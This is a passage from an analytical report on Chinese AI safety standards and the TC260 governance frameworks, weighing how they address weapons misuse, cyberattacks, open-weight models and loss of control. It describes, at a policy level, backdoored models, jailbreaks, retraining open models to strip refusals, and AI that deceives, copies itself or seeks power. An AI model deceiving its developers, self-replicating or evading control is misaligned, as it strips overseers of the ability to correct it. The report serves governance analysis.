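| Questions to answer | 300 questions | At most 15 refusals | 12 (4% refused) |

The model passes every test. The company has good evidence that its model usually avoids the content on the list and still answers ordinary questions about China.

If the same model gave competent help to someone who wanted to grow a dangerous pathogen, the results in the table could be the same, because the company didn't have to include questions about pathogens. Even if it had included 20 in a bank of 2,000, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten of them, and the model could fail all ten and lose only one percentage point. The pass mark applies to all the risks together, with no minimum for any single risk, so a provider can pass with a model that fails completely on one rare but very serious kind of request.

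The refusal tests wouldn't reliably catch this model either, because they only have to cover the first two categories. The company would again choose whether to include a question about pathogens.

Even a better set of questions would measure only how the model answers, not the full extent of its abilities. A model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent may still know how, and if its weights are public, someone else may be able to retrain it to answer. Self-replication is even harder to test with a question bank, because an evaluator would have to give the model tools and access to a computer and watch what it does. Neither TC260-003 nor the 2025 standard includes such a test.

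A harmless model and a dangerous one can both pass. TC260 could extend the procedure to cover weapons fairly easily by adding a risk to the list, requiring a minimum number of questions and preferably setting a separate pass mark. Tests for deception or self-replication would need a different method.

### The sentence on deception, malware and weapons

The passage on catastrophic risk is at the end of chapter 4 (general provisions) of TC260-003. In it, TC260 tells providers to "pay close attention" to long-term dangers from generative AI and to treat with caution any system that might be able to trick people, copy itself or alter itself. They should also focus on the danger that people will use generative AI to "write malware or create biological or chemical weapons". The passage does not mention nuclear or radiological weapons.

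TC260 added the sentence in the four and a half months after the October 2023 draft, which had nothing like it. The addition is striking for a document about chatbot content because it covers weapons misuse, cyberattack and some of the abilities that could lead to loss of control. The Interim Measures have no specific provision on any of these subjects.

The sentence is worded as a duty, with the verb *ying* ("shall"), which TC260 also uses for its firm requirements. But the required actions are to pay attention, be cautious and focus. TC260 set no test or threshold and did not ask for a written record. The assessment covers chapters 5 to 8, so a provider did not have to report on the sentence. A company could comply by thinking about the matter, and a regulator could not tell from its report whether it had done so.

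TC260 removed the sentence in the draft national standard of 17 May 2024, which was to replace TC260-003. AI Safety in China (2025), a newsletter from Concordia AI, noted the removal and found that the final version did not restore the reference. TC260-003 still contained the sentence, and providers' self-assessments largely followed that document five months later, in October 2024.

Neither the May 2024 draft nor the newsletter gives a reason for the removal, so any explanation is an inference. The sentence may not have suited a document that people have to check clause by clause. Nearly every requirement in the final standard comes with an evaluation method and an expected result, which would be hard to write for an instruction to "pay close attention".

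The removal may also have been incidental. TC260 replaced all of chapter 4, including the instruction to submit a report when filing and a reminder to obey other laws. The new chapter covers the key issues that generative AI services "currently face", so speculative abilities such as self-replication would not have fit there.

A third possibility is that TC260 was already planning to deal with these dangers elsewhere. It published Framework 1.0 less than four months after the draft. That timing is the only evidence for this explanation here, while the text of the drafts gives some support to the other two. Under any of the three explanations, the document that companies use for filing lost a sentence with little force and gained no stronger requirement in its place.

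### Other companies' models and the supply of chips

Many AI services run on a foundation model from another developer. In October 2023 TC260 proposed that providers using foundation models for research and development use only models filed with the authorities. Read literally, this would have barred a company from experimenting with an unfiled model even if it never offered the result to anyone. It also conflicted with the Interim Measures, which exclude research that does not reach the public.

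TC260-003 has a narrower rule, which requires a provider that bases its service on a third party's foundation model to use one that has completed filing. A start-up can build its chatbot on a filed model from Alibaba, but not on an American model that nobody has filed in China, even if the weights are free to download. The rule doesn't prohibit the start-up from studying the American model internally.

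This rule was the closest the requirements came to regulating foundation models themselves. It gave developers a commercial reason to file, because their customers could not otherwise launch a compliant service. It also meant the regulator did not have to check the same unknown model again in every product built on it. But the assessment for filing was the content assessment described above, so customers learned very little from it about whether the underlying model could help with weapons.

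The May 2024 draft omits the rule, and it did not return in 2025. The remaining provision on foundation models recommends that providers tell the public which one they use. The omission probably matters less in practice than the change in wording suggests, because the Interim Measures still require foundation models to come from lawful sources, and the CAC can still ask about the underlying model when it considers a filing. The standard no longer expressly prohibits providers from relying on an unfiled foreign model, but a provider that did so would be taking a considerable risk.

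The supply-chain clause was also dropped later. It first appeared in TC260-003, and CSET's translators singled it out as a notable addition. Providers had to assess the supply-chain security of the chips, software, tools and computing power they used to train and run the model, especially whether supply would be continuous and stable. TC260 also recommended chips that support secure start-up, in which the hardware checks software for tampering before running it.

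The emphasis on continuity suggests that TC260 was more concerned about American export controls than about sabotage, although it did not say so. The clause didn't prohibit foreign chips, so a company that depended on Nvidia could presumably comply by assessing the risk of losing its supply. TC260 kept the clause in the May 2024 draft and dropped it from the final standard without giving a reason in the text. The clause did not control dangerous models, because assessing whether a company can keep buying chips does not restrict what it trains with them.

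### What the 2025 version added

The most useful addition is probably the requirement that question banks cover every language a service supports. Previously, a developer could have tested its model in Chinese alone, but a model that refuses a request in one language may accept it in another. The rule improves testing for the 31 risks but does not add new ones. The banks must also cover every kind of output, such as images and audio, a change that TC260 had already made in the May 2024 draft.

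TC260 also added a section on models that run on a user's own device, such as a phone. The provider must activate the service through official channels when someone first uses it, and send security updates when the device is online. The device needs a security module that checks output against keywords and keeps logs that can be uploaded or exported. A provider that finds a security flaw in the model must repair it promptly, for example by sending a patch.

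These rules suit a phone manufacturer that keeps a connection to its customers much better than they suit open-weight models, because someone who downloads the weights can run them without the security module and never connect to the developer's server. According to AI Safety in China, the rules might become relevant to some open-source models that organisations run on their own premises, but it was unclear how anyone would enforce them. The rules also mainly cover content moderation. If a model has dangerous capabilities, a keyword filter on the device is weak protection against an owner who wants to remove it.

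Another new clause requires providers to inspect models regularly for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model behave differently when it receives a particular input. Providers must deal with any they find, for instance by further training or by "unlearning", a technique for removing something a model has learned. This clause is the closest the 2025 standard comes to a check for hidden behaviour. But an attacker normally creates a backdoor by interfering with the model or its data, and the clause does not cover a model that has learned to deceive its developers without outside interference. The assessment consists of reviewing the provider's technical plans and records.

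The final standard also keeps the May 2024 draft's requirement that providers establish "model emergency management measures". It doesn't define an emergency or require a plan for shutting down a model that behaves dangerously, though a provider could include one. TC260 added social governance and public security to the standard's list of important uses that need protection in proportion to the risk. The list already included critical infrastructure, medicine and finance.

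The additions make the requirements more thorough on the risks they already covered. AI Safety in China similarly described the final standards as focused on risks in today's deployed models rather than emerging or future risks.

### The standards on training data and annotation

Two companion standards were published and took effect on the same dates as GB/T 45654-2025. The first, GB/T 45652-2025, is SAMR's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025). It applies to pre-training, in which a model acquires general knowledge from very large amounts of data, and to fine-tuning, in which the developer adapts the model with more specialised data.

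The 2024 draft, available as CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2025), requires providers to record where their data came from, down to the web address, and attach that information to every sample. They must also identify content that falls under the 29 risks and take measures, such as filtering, to make the model less likely to produce it. For fine-tuning data that another AI system generated, they must record which version of the system they used and when.

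SESEC (2024) reported that the draft was also meant to counter data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data. According to AI Safety in China, the final version adds provisions on checking AI-generated data for hallucinations, or plausible but false statements. Filtering could in principle also keep detailed information about weapons out of a model. But the 29 risks are the same as in the main standard, so providers have no specific instruction to look for such information.

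The other companion, GB/T 45674-2025, covers annotation, the work of labelling data or writing and ranking model answers so that a model can learn from them. TC260 distinguishes functional annotation, which teaches a model to perform tasks, from safety annotation, which teaches it to respond safely. The 2024 draft of the standard, which CSET translated as *Generative Artificial Intelligence Data Annotation Safety Specifications (Draft for Feedback)* (2025), recommended that safety annotation make up at least 30 per cent of the annotations for fine-tuning. It also stated a preference for annotation platforms made in China.

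AI Safety in China reported that the final version reduced the share from 30 per cent to 3 per cent and added a minimum of 200 items for each risk. SAMR's *GenAI data annotation security specification* (2025) confirms the 3 per cent figure, but as a recommendation, using the verb *yi* ("should"). The draft's 30 per cent was also a recommendation. Calling either percentage a requirement is therefore slightly misleading, although companies preparing a filing may well treat them as requirements.

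For a dataset of one million fine-tuning annotations, the recommended amount of safety annotation falls from 300,000 items under the draft to 30,000 under the final standard. The new minimum of 200 items for each of 31 risks, or 6,200 in total, is more than 3 per cent of any dataset with fewer than about 207,000 annotations. A company with 50,000 annotations would therefore have needed 15,000 safety items under the draft and needs 6,200 under the final standard.

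Cost is a likely reason for the change, though this is an inference. People have to write or review much of this material, and the main standard requires a reviewer to approve every safety annotation. A fixed share also makes little sense because a developer who adds a great deal of programming or mathematics data does not need proportionally more examples of how to decline a political question. The change probably lowers compliance costs much more than it raises catastrophic risk, because the minimum applies to the 31 listed risks, none of which specifically concerns weapons or loss of control.

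### Why companies follow a voluntary standard

SESEC described TC260-003 as a clear standard for the security assessment in Article 17 of the Interim Measures. The document also gave regulators a reference for judging the result. A company that ignored it did not break the law, but would have gone to the CAC without the report that officials expected.

AI Safety in China considers all three 2025 standards de facto requirements because providers must submit documents such as their keyword libraries and evaluation datasets when they register. The wording of the main standard has nonetheless become weaker on this point. The instruction to submit a report disappeared in May 2024, and the final version only mentions in its introduction that it supports filing. The pressure on companies to comply now comes almost entirely from how the CAC handles filings.

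The regulator has considerable discretion. Under TC260-003, a provider could use a different method if it explained the method in detail and proved that it was equally safe. A provider that had taken measures but still fell short of a requirement had to describe how it planned to meet it. A service that failed parts of the assessment was rated as "partially" meeting the requirements, and TC260 did not specify whether such a service could launch. The legal representative, the head of the safety assessment and the person responsible for the assessment's legal part all had to sign an in-house report, so senior managers could not easily blame a junior employee for a false one.

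Officials could use the same discretion, without new legislation, to ask for more than the standard contains, including tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons, which Ng thought plausible in 2024. A company that wanted its filing accepted would have little choice but to cooperate. But officials have this leverage only over companies that need to file. The 2025 standard is primarily for services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people, and a laboratory that keeps a powerful model for its own use does not need to file.

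## The 2024 AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260 released Framework 1.0 on 9 September 2024 at the main forum of China Cybersecurity Week in Guangzhou, as Xinhua's *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024) reported. In fewer than 30 pages, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) lists 26 risks, from poor labelling of training data to AI that tries to take control from humans. It also advises developers who have never released anything to the public, whom the Interim Measures do not cover. The advice is fairly concrete on weapons, weak on cyberattacks and almost absent on loss of control.

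### Why TC260 wrote it

The framework's official text gives only one source, the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced at the Belt and Road Forum on 18 October 2023 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) is a short statement of principles for all countries. It supports testing AI according to risk levels and joint action against misuse by terrorists and organised criminals. It also calls on the organisations that develop AI to ensure that it "always remains under human control". *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) traces that phrase to soft guidance issued in 2021 by an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology. Xi's use of the phrase made it a principle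 of the top leadership.

Gao Lin, the head of the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, proposed in November 2023 that standards drafters use the Initiative as a guiding framework, SESEC reported. When Framework 1.0 came out ten months later, Gao called it one of the year's "landmark achievements" and said it developed the Initiative's ideas on tiered classification, agile governance and shared governance, according to MLex's *Update to China's AI framework* (2024).

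Like the Initiative, the Framework is partly diplomatic. *Governance framework promotes AI security* (Qiu, 2024) reported that TC260 issued its own English version and hoped to contribute to a globally recognised system of AI governance. The Initiative's complaint about "unilateral coercive measures" against the AI supply chain reappears in the Framework as a safety risk, and its support for open-source AI reappears as a governance measure.

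The Party's Third Plenum of July 2024 is a likely second source, although the Framework does not mention it. The plenum, a meeting of the Central Committee, produced a long reform plan with a single clause on AI safety, calling on China to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Bit Wise's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum* noted that the plan deals with generative AI in a separate sentence, in the passage on cyberspace and public opinion. The safety clause appears alongside disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biosecurity. Sheehan concludes from this placement that the leadership had large-scale threats to the public in mind rather than the content of chatbots' answers.

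That is a reasonable inference, but the official explanations were less consistent. One mentioned employment, privacy and international norms, while an article in the *People's Daily* called for research to keep general-purpose large models safe and controllable. Official study materials, which Xi co-edited, recommended "forward looking prevention", according to Ng. The CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, discussed the plenum in an interview that August and promised standards for safety testing and emergency response. But AI Safety in China reported that the misuse he described was leaked personal information, fabricated news and intellectual property infringement.

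China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) presents the Framework as a first indication of what the plenum's oversight system might look like. The plenum probably did not start the project, because the Framework came out less than eight weeks after the meeting ended. TC260 had also begun drafting a wider system of AI safety standards by June 2024, according to SESEC's *China Releases AI Safety Governance Framework*. More plausibly, the plenum gave political support to work already under way and made it easier to include weapons and loss of control.

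### Two classes of risk

TC260 distinguishes inherent risks, which come from flaws in the technology, from application risks, which come from how people use it. Some commentary credits the Framework with a third class of "derivative" risks, but the official text has only these two:

| Class | Category | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Models and algorithms | 6 | Unexplainable decisions, bias, false output |
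| Inherent | Data | 4 | Unlawful collection, poisoned data, leaks |
| Inherent | AI systems | 3 | Backdoors, attacks on computing infrastructure, loss of chip supplies |
| Application | Cyberspace | 5 | Harmful content, cyberattacks, flaws inherited from foundation models |
| Application | Real world | 3 | Accidents, crime, weapons |
| Application | Cognition | 2 | Information bubbles, "cognitive warfare" |
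| Application | Ethics | 3 | Discrimination, disruption of the social order, uncontrollable AI |

The rest of the document covers responses to these risks. Section 4 lists technical measures for developers, service providers and users. Section 5 lists ten governance measures, most of which only the state could carry out, such as registering powerful systems. Section 6 gives guidelines for model developers, service providers, users in key areas such as government and critical infrastructure, and the general public.

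DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) points out that the Framework sorts risks by type, not severity. TC260's list therefore gives an attempt by AI to seize control from humans the same formal standing as a chatbot's failure to tell users it is a chatbot. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, has four levels of risk with different rules for each.

A table at the end of the Framework matches every risk with technical measures. These are its entries for the four risks most relevant to foundation models and catastrophic harm:

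| Clause | Risk | Matching technical measures |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2.1(d) | Abuse for cyberattacks | Protect the model from interference and tampering during operation |
| 3.2.1(e) | Flaws passed on through reuse of models | The same protection, and a safeguard for sensitive personal information and important data in outputs |
| 3.2.2(c) | Misuse of dual-use items and technologies | Limit functions and services; trace end use |
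| 3.2.4(c) | AI becoming uncontrollable | Emergency management and control measures in key sectors |

TC260 matches risks only with measures from the corresponding part of section 4, so data risks, for example, get only data measures. This explains some odd gaps, and a careful developer would also look for useful advice elsewhere in the document.

### Weapons

Clause 3.2.2(c) covers dual-use knowledge, which has both civilian and military uses. TC260 warns that AI could greatly reduce the skill a layperson needs to design, make, obtain or use missiles and nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The clause also covers cyber weapons that automatically find and exploit vulnerabilities in a wide range of targets. TC260-003's one sentence on the subject mentioned only malware, biological weapons and chemical weapons. Neither document names radiological weapons, though the clause's list of weapons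 is open-ended.

The framework proposes three main countermeasures: developers should keep sensitive data on these weapons out of training data, providers should limit what their systems do, and a system's end use should be easier to trace.

The instruction on training data is the most specific of the three, and the only one that affects what a model learns. But TC260 does not define "sensitive" data. Removing explicit instructions for making a nerve agent is uncontroversial, but much of the knowledge behind them is ordinary chemistry, which a developer would want to keep. A model trained on it might still work out some of the missing steps, or find them online if it can search the web. In the closing table, TC260 matches the training data instruction with the risks of improper training data and data leaks, but not with weapons misuse. The omission is probably a result of the table's layout,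 since the instruction itself names the weapons.

Under the framework, providers should also remove features that people might abuse and keep a system within its "preset scope". This is sensible for a tool that only reads X-rays, but much harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot, which covers almost any topic and will discuss biology with both a student and someone planning a poisoning.

End-use tracing resembles export control, where a seller checks who the buyer is and what the goods are for. A company that runs a model on its own servers can similarly identify its customers and look for suspicious patterns in their requests. TC260 does not specify what records to keep or for how long. Tracing fails almost completely for open-weight models, because the developer cannot see what people do with a copy on their own computers. Yet section 5 recommends making AI technologies available "under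 open-source terms", and TC260 does not discuss how this conflicts with tracing.

### Cyberattacks

TC260 says AI can help attackers carry out ordinary cyberattacks by finding vulnerabilities, cracking passwords, writing malicious code, sending phishing emails, scanning networks and manipulating people. It adds that AI makes attacks easier to launch and harder to defend against.

The closing table matches this risk with a measure that protects a model from interference so that its outputs stay reliable, but the measure does not address the risk that the model will help somebody attack others. China Media Project reads the Framework as also asking for protection against harmful prompts. On that reading, the measure would cover jailbreaks, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its restrictions, but not a model that writes malware for anyone who asks.

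The advice for cyber weapons is better because they fall under the dual-use clause, which includes limits on functions. The same malicious code could fall under either clause, and TC260 does not say where an ordinary attack tool becomes a cyber weapon. A developer that took the risk seriously would apply the stronger measures to both ordinary attack tools and cyber weapons.

### Flaws inherited from foundation models

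Clause 3.2.1(e) is the only one in the English text that mentions foundation models by name. It says developers commonly build applications by adapting a foundation model, and security flaws in the original will pass to the models built on it. For example, if somebody has hidden a backdoor in an open-weight model, a bank that adapts the model to answer customers' questions may inherit the backdoor without knowing, and so may hundreds of other companies.

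TC260 correctly traces the problem to the foundation model. This was important for Chinese regulation because the Interim Measures put most duties on the company that offers the service. But neither of the framework's two corresponding measures would repair a flaw in the foundation model or require its developer to warn the companies that use it.

The AI Safety Governance Framework recommends that developers follow secure development standards to remove as many flaws as possible. It also recommends that service providers review developers' "responsibility statements" so that responsibility can be traced back through every model in the chain. TC260 does not say what a developer must put in such a statement. The clause also covers only security flaws, but a foundation model that can help design a pathogen may pass that ability on to models built from it, even if its own code and weights have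 no defects.

### AI that humans cannot control

The last risk listed is loss of control, described as a possible future in which AI acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and tries to take control from humans. The official English version calls this "a risk". China Media Project's more literal translation of the Chinese, that the possibility "is not ruled out", sounds more tentative.

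The clause is more dramatic than the sentence in TC260-003. It adds the pursuit of resources and power, but omits the ability to deceive people and to self-modify. Self-awareness is an odd addition, because an AI system would not need to be conscious to copy itself or resist being switched off. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) still found no established definition of loss of control for AI in the Chinese literature.

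TC260 classes loss of control over AI as an ethical risk, together with discrimination and changing attitudes to work, education and having children. Section 4.2.4 has two technical measures for ethical risks. One deals with discrimination, and the other advises that AI systems in government, critical infrastructure and areas affecting public safety have efficient emergency management and control measures. The closing table matches this second measure with both uncontrollable AI and disruption of the social order, so loss of control has no technical measure of its own.

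The emergency measure could still be valuable. A power company that uses AI to manage its grid ought to be able to disconnect the AI quickly. But the measure depends on where people use a system rather than what it can do, so it does not cover a very capable model in a laboratory, where dangerous behaviour might first appear.

In Section 5, TC260 calls for research into transparency and error correction in AI decision-making, partly to prevent harm from "unintended decisions made by AI systems". It also wants the state to share information about incidents, draw up emergency plans and hold drills. These proposals are general enough to cover loss of control, although the closing table links them only to inherent risks. None of the ten governance measures specifically mentions containing a system that copies itself, testing whether a model can copy itself, or stopping its training.

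The developers' guidelines are slightly more relevant. They recommend "effective and reliable alignment algorithms", meaning methods of making a model behave as people intend, to keep "value and ethical risks" under control. This recommendation probably covers loss of control, which TC260 counts as an ethical risk. The guidelines also say developers should test models in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments, and be able to return a commercial product to an earlier version, though this would not remove copies that had already spread.

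The Framework's only explicit instruction to keep AI under human control is in its guidelines for users in key areas, who should also be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident. The Initiative assigns responsibility for human control to the organisations that develop AI. The Framework was supposed to implement the Initiative, but it gives developers less responsibility for human control.

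AI Safety in China concluded that the technical measures largely lack provisions for frontier risks. This is accurate for loss of control and ordinary cyberattacks, but it slightly understates the coverage of weapons, which two of the measures name directly.

### From public services to the whole life cycle

The Framework applies to AI at every stage from system design through research, training, testing and deployment to maintenance, and does not exclude research or internal use. A company that trains a powerful model and keeps it in-house falls outside the Interim Measures, but is clearly a developer as TC260 uses the term. TC260 would expect it to secure its training environment, check for bias, run regular safety tests and write detailed reports on the results.

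The guidelines for developers extend the scope of governance to the stage at which a developer can still change what a model learns, but the advice is mostly good engineering practice. The developer chooses its own test objectives and the "safety and security dimensions" to cover, so it can follow the guidelines without testing whether a model helps with weapons. It does not have to share the report with anyone outside the company. Service providers should report safety incidents to the authorities, but the guidelines for developers contain no such instruction, even for a model that tries to copy itself during a test. TC260 did want the state to set up a reporting system with developers and providers.

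In its most ambitious proposal, in section 5.1, TC260 suggests registering AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold" and those in specific industries, and requiring them to have adequate safety protection from design to maintenance. Unlike the existing filing system, this registration would depend partly on how powerful a system is, so it could cover models the public never uses.

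TC260 gives no figure for the threshold and does not explain how to measure "reasoning capacities", which agency would keep the register or whether a developer must register before training begins. DLA Piper interprets the passage as a plan to replace a regime that covers all AI systems with one that requires approval only for systems above a threshold or in particular sectors. That interpretation overstates both the proposal and the reach of the current rules. TC260 proposes registration and does not mention approval or an end to existing filings. The current assessment applies only to public services that could sway opinion or mobilise people.

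### What voluntary guidance can achieve

*China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework* (Mark, 2024) describes the framework as non-binding but helpful guidance. China Media Project calls it a roadmap, "or even a wishlist". Both descriptions fit, and many of the recommendations are so vague that no one could prove a developer had ignored them.

Vagueness has some advantages for a regulator. TC260 could list self-replication as a danger without first designing a test for it. It can also revise the text much more easily than a law, and Geopolitechs describes the annual updates as a way for the CAC to keep its influence without issuing new binding rules. An official who wanted a company to test for weapons misuse during filing could now cite a published document that lists the risk.

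SESEC expected new Chinese standards to follow the Framework's basic elements. Four drafts were open for comment at the time: the requirements for generative AI services, the two companion standards on training data and annotation, and a standard on labelling AI-generated content. The Framework's warnings about catastrophic risk had little visible effect on the first three, which still focused on current harms in their final versions, as AI Safety in China observed. Even the standard on training data did not adopt the Framework's instruction to exclude weapons data. TC260 had written the drafts before it published the Framework and may have preferred to finish them as planned.

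Regulators acted much faster on labelling. The Framework calls for rules on visible and hidden labels for AI-generated content, and the CAC published draft rules only five days later, on 14 September 2024, so officials must have been working on them already. The Framework's recommendations were therefore a good guide to what regulators would do next where they already had a plan, but there was no comparable draft for weapons or loss of control.

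## The 2025 AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260 and CNCERT released Framework 2.0 on 15 September 2025, during that year's cybersecurity week. Like the first edition, it is not binding. It adds a principle on preventing loss of control, a third class of risks, and a five-level scheme for grading risks, and it covers open-weight models in much more detail. The countermeasures have improved less evenly than the descriptions of the risks. TC260 now proposes emergency stops for AI that escapes human control, but almost no measures against criminals who retrain an open-weight model.

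### Who wrote it and why they revised it so soon

CNCERT organised the drafting under the CAC's guidance. According to Sheehan and Singer, the acknowledgements include China's most influential government-adjacent technical organisations, leading laboratories and universities, and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. Alibaba publishes open-weight models, so at least one contributor had direct experience with them and a commercial interest in how the document treated them, though the acknowledgements don't show what each contributor argued for.

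In the preface, the drafters say that AI had advanced "beyond expectation" in the year since the first edition. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, reports two examples from the preface. One is the arrival of powerful reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer. The other is the release of capable "lightweight" open models, which make AI much easier to deploy because they are small enough to run on fairly modest hardware.

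Both developments matter for catastrophic risk. A model that reasons better can give more help to someone attempting a difficult and dangerous project, and a small open model can run on a computer that no provider monitors, where regulators cannot in practice enforce the Interim Measures.

TC260 also reorganised its practical guidelines. Framework 1.0 already covered AI from design to maintenance, but it addressed its guidelines to groups such as developers, service providers and users. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes the new guidelines as following the AI life cycle instead. They cover research and development, deployment, operation and use, and Geopolitechs counts more than 30 measures in all. Under these guidelines, for example, developers should be able to restore an earlier version of a model, those deploying it should check third-party tools for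 vulnerabilities, and operators should keep logs and watermark the output.

Geopolitechs calls the first edition a "declaration" and the second an "instruction manual". The second label fits the guidance on ordinary engineering, where a company can check whether it keeps logs or has a rollback mechanism, but it is too generous for the guidance on catastrophic risks, where several instructions are still only one sentence long.

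### A principle on loss of control and a third class of risks

Framework 2.0 adds a fifth governing principle, on trustworthy application and preventing loss of control, which TC260 kept in the 2026 edition. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025) summarises it as a call for trustworthy AI that avoids uncontrollable risks to "human survival and development". The principle gives loss of control more prominence than it had in the first edition, which placed it last in its list of risks.

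An appendix on the fundamental principles for trustworthy AI supports the new principle. It puts human control first and also covers value alignment, the effort to make AI act according to human values. Companies do not have to follow this guidance, so Jiang overstates it in writing that the appendix "mandates" both.

The third class is derivative risks, the wider effects on society and the environment when many people use AI. TC260 mentioned a few of these effects in 2024, in a short and ambiguous passage on changing attitudes to employment, having children and education. It now goes much further, warning that demand for traditional labour could fall markedly as capital, technology and data become more important to the economy. Disorderly construction of computing facilities could strain supplies of electricity, land and water. People may become emotionally dependent on AI products that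 imitate human company, or lose some of their ability to learn and do research on their own.

The class also includes the possibility that AI will break free of human control. TC260 had previously listed this as an ethical risk of using AI, alongside discrimination. The new placement better reflects the size of the possible harm, but it is still slightly odd. Unemployment and water shortages are side effects of AI that works as intended and is widely used, whereas a model could start to resist its developers in a laboratory before anybody has used it. A company that checked for derivative risks only after launching a product would therefore be too late to catch this one before release.

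### Knowledge about weapons

TC260 describes the weapons risk as "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons". Radiological weapons are again missing from the name. TC260 explains more clearly than in 2024 how an AI system acquires this knowledge, and identifies two sources.

One source is training, because developers use broad collections of text that may include basic knowledge relevant to these weapons. Sheehan and Singer consider the passage perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern training inevitably takes in dual-use knowledge.

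The other source is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a collection of documents, or the web, for passages relevant to the user's question and gives them to the model to use in its answer. Companies like it because it keeps answers up to date and lets a chatbot work from their own files. It also lets a model explain something that was never in its training data. TC260 warns that extremists and terrorists could acquire relevant knowledge this way, and might even design, make and use such weapons.

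The main technical countermeasure that Sheehan and Singer quote is to "ensure exclusion" of sensitive data about these weapons when developers train a model. This advice is nearly the same as in the first edition, and it addresses only one of the two sources, the training data. If a developer removes every paper on making nerve agents from the training data, but a customer then connects the model to a large library of chemistry journals, the model can retrieve one of the missing papers and explain the difficult parts. Preventing that would require restricting what the system can search, or checking the retrieved passages and the answer. The logs that operators should keep could help investigators afterwards but wouldn't stop the model from answering.

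Excluding data has one important advantage over teaching a model to refuse. If the weights are public, a user may be able to remove the refusals with further training, but can't recover knowledge the model never had. The user would have to find the dangerous material and train the model on it, which is an obstacle for an amateur, though a smaller one for a well-organised group.

Developers will also miss some of the sensitive data because the collections are too large to read. Unlearning, which removes knowledge after training, could remove some of what filters miss. AI Safety in China describes a method from Peking University and Tsinghua University that erases information from a model's internal representations in a way meant to survive retraining. In the researchers' tests, it worked better than the alternatives on a set of questions about hazardous knowledge. TC260 could reasonably recommend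 such methods alongside data filtering, although success on a set of questions doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone.

Filtering is harder for specialised biological models because they learn from protein sequences and structures, which a filter that looks for documents about weapons would miss. Researchers at three Chinese and two American universities built a test from 429 toxins and viral proteins and tried to make protein models reproduce them. Their attacks succeeded up to 70 per cent of the time, despite the models' safety filters. Making a weapon takes much more than producing a sequence on a computer, but the result suggests that "sensitive data" needs a much more exact definition in biology than a general instruction can give.

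### Open-weight models and "malicious models"

The Chinese government has generally supported open-source AI, and Framework 1.0 recommended it. Sheehan and Singer call the second edition the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks from open-weight models. TC260 describes two different problems.

The 2025 framework warns that defects in an open model can pass to everything people build on it, and may grow worse in the process. In 2024, TC260 made this point about foundation models in general. Thousands of companies may download and adapt an open model without telling the original developer.

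The other problem is deliberate misuse. TC260 warns that open foundation models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'". A gang could download a capable model, train away its refusals, retrain it on phishing emails or malicious code, and run the result on the gang's own computers.

Criminal AI tools already circulate in open-source communities. In a 2025 report, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, found that KawaiiGPT and other black-market tools had spread on GitHub in September 2025, the month Framework 2.0 came out. ChinAI, a newsletter on Chinese writing about AI, highlighted this example. Some criminals may not need to retrain a model. AI Safety in China reported that a major state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient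 safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

To address these risks, TC260 proposes stronger "assessment of security flaws propagation from foundation models and open-source models". The measure suits inherited defects reasonably well. A bank should check an open model for hidden backdoors before adapting it, and the developer should check before releasing it. But the sentence doesn't assign the work to either, so each could assume the other has done it.

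Checking for security flaws is nearly useless against malicious models. The checks are meant to protect a model's users, but in this case the user is the criminal, and a model without flaws would serve a criminal better than a defective one. Sheehan and Singer find the mitigation "unsatisfying".

A better measure would have to come before release, because a developer can't recall copies of a model afterwards. *Beyond the binary*, a report on open-weight models by the European think tank CFG, also says that nobody can contain a model once it is released, and that others can fine-tune it to get around its safeguards. Before release, a developer could try to retrain its own model for harmful purposes, see how much effort that takes, and withhold the weights if the result is dangerous enough.

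Technical defences may also help. AI Safety in China describes one from South China University of Technology, which trains a model to give irrelevant but harmless answers to dangerous requests. For example, the model might respond to a question about making a bomb by explaining how to make coffee. If an attacker then fine-tunes the model to obey harmful requests, its general ability to follow instructions breaks down, so it is of little use to the attacker. The researchers found that this defence beat others on several benchmarks, though determined attackers may well find ways around it.

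Some of the people closest to Chinese AI policy seem willing to go further than TC260 did. In an article in *Science*, also covered by AI Safety in China, a group of Chinese experts noted that China's rules exempt the open release of models, which they said helps innovation. They also acknowledged that misuse of open models could pose "extreme risks" and suggested "a more cautious approach" at the frontier. The group included Zhou Hui and Zhang Linghan, who led the drafting of two scholarly proposals for an AI law, and employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek. Their support for caution is very general, but it weakens the argument that Chinese industry would reject any such measure.

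### Keeping humans in control

TC260 largely repeats its 2024 warning about loss of human control, but now adds that AI may go through sudden and unexpected "leaps" in intelligence. In Jiang's English version, AI might then begin "autonomously acquiring external resources, self-replicating, developing self-awareness and seeking external power", and compete with humanity for control.

If AI abilities can leap suddenly, controls have to be in place beforehand, because tests on the previous model may be a poor guide to the new one. With smooth growth, a developer can test each model, notice problems developing and respond in time.

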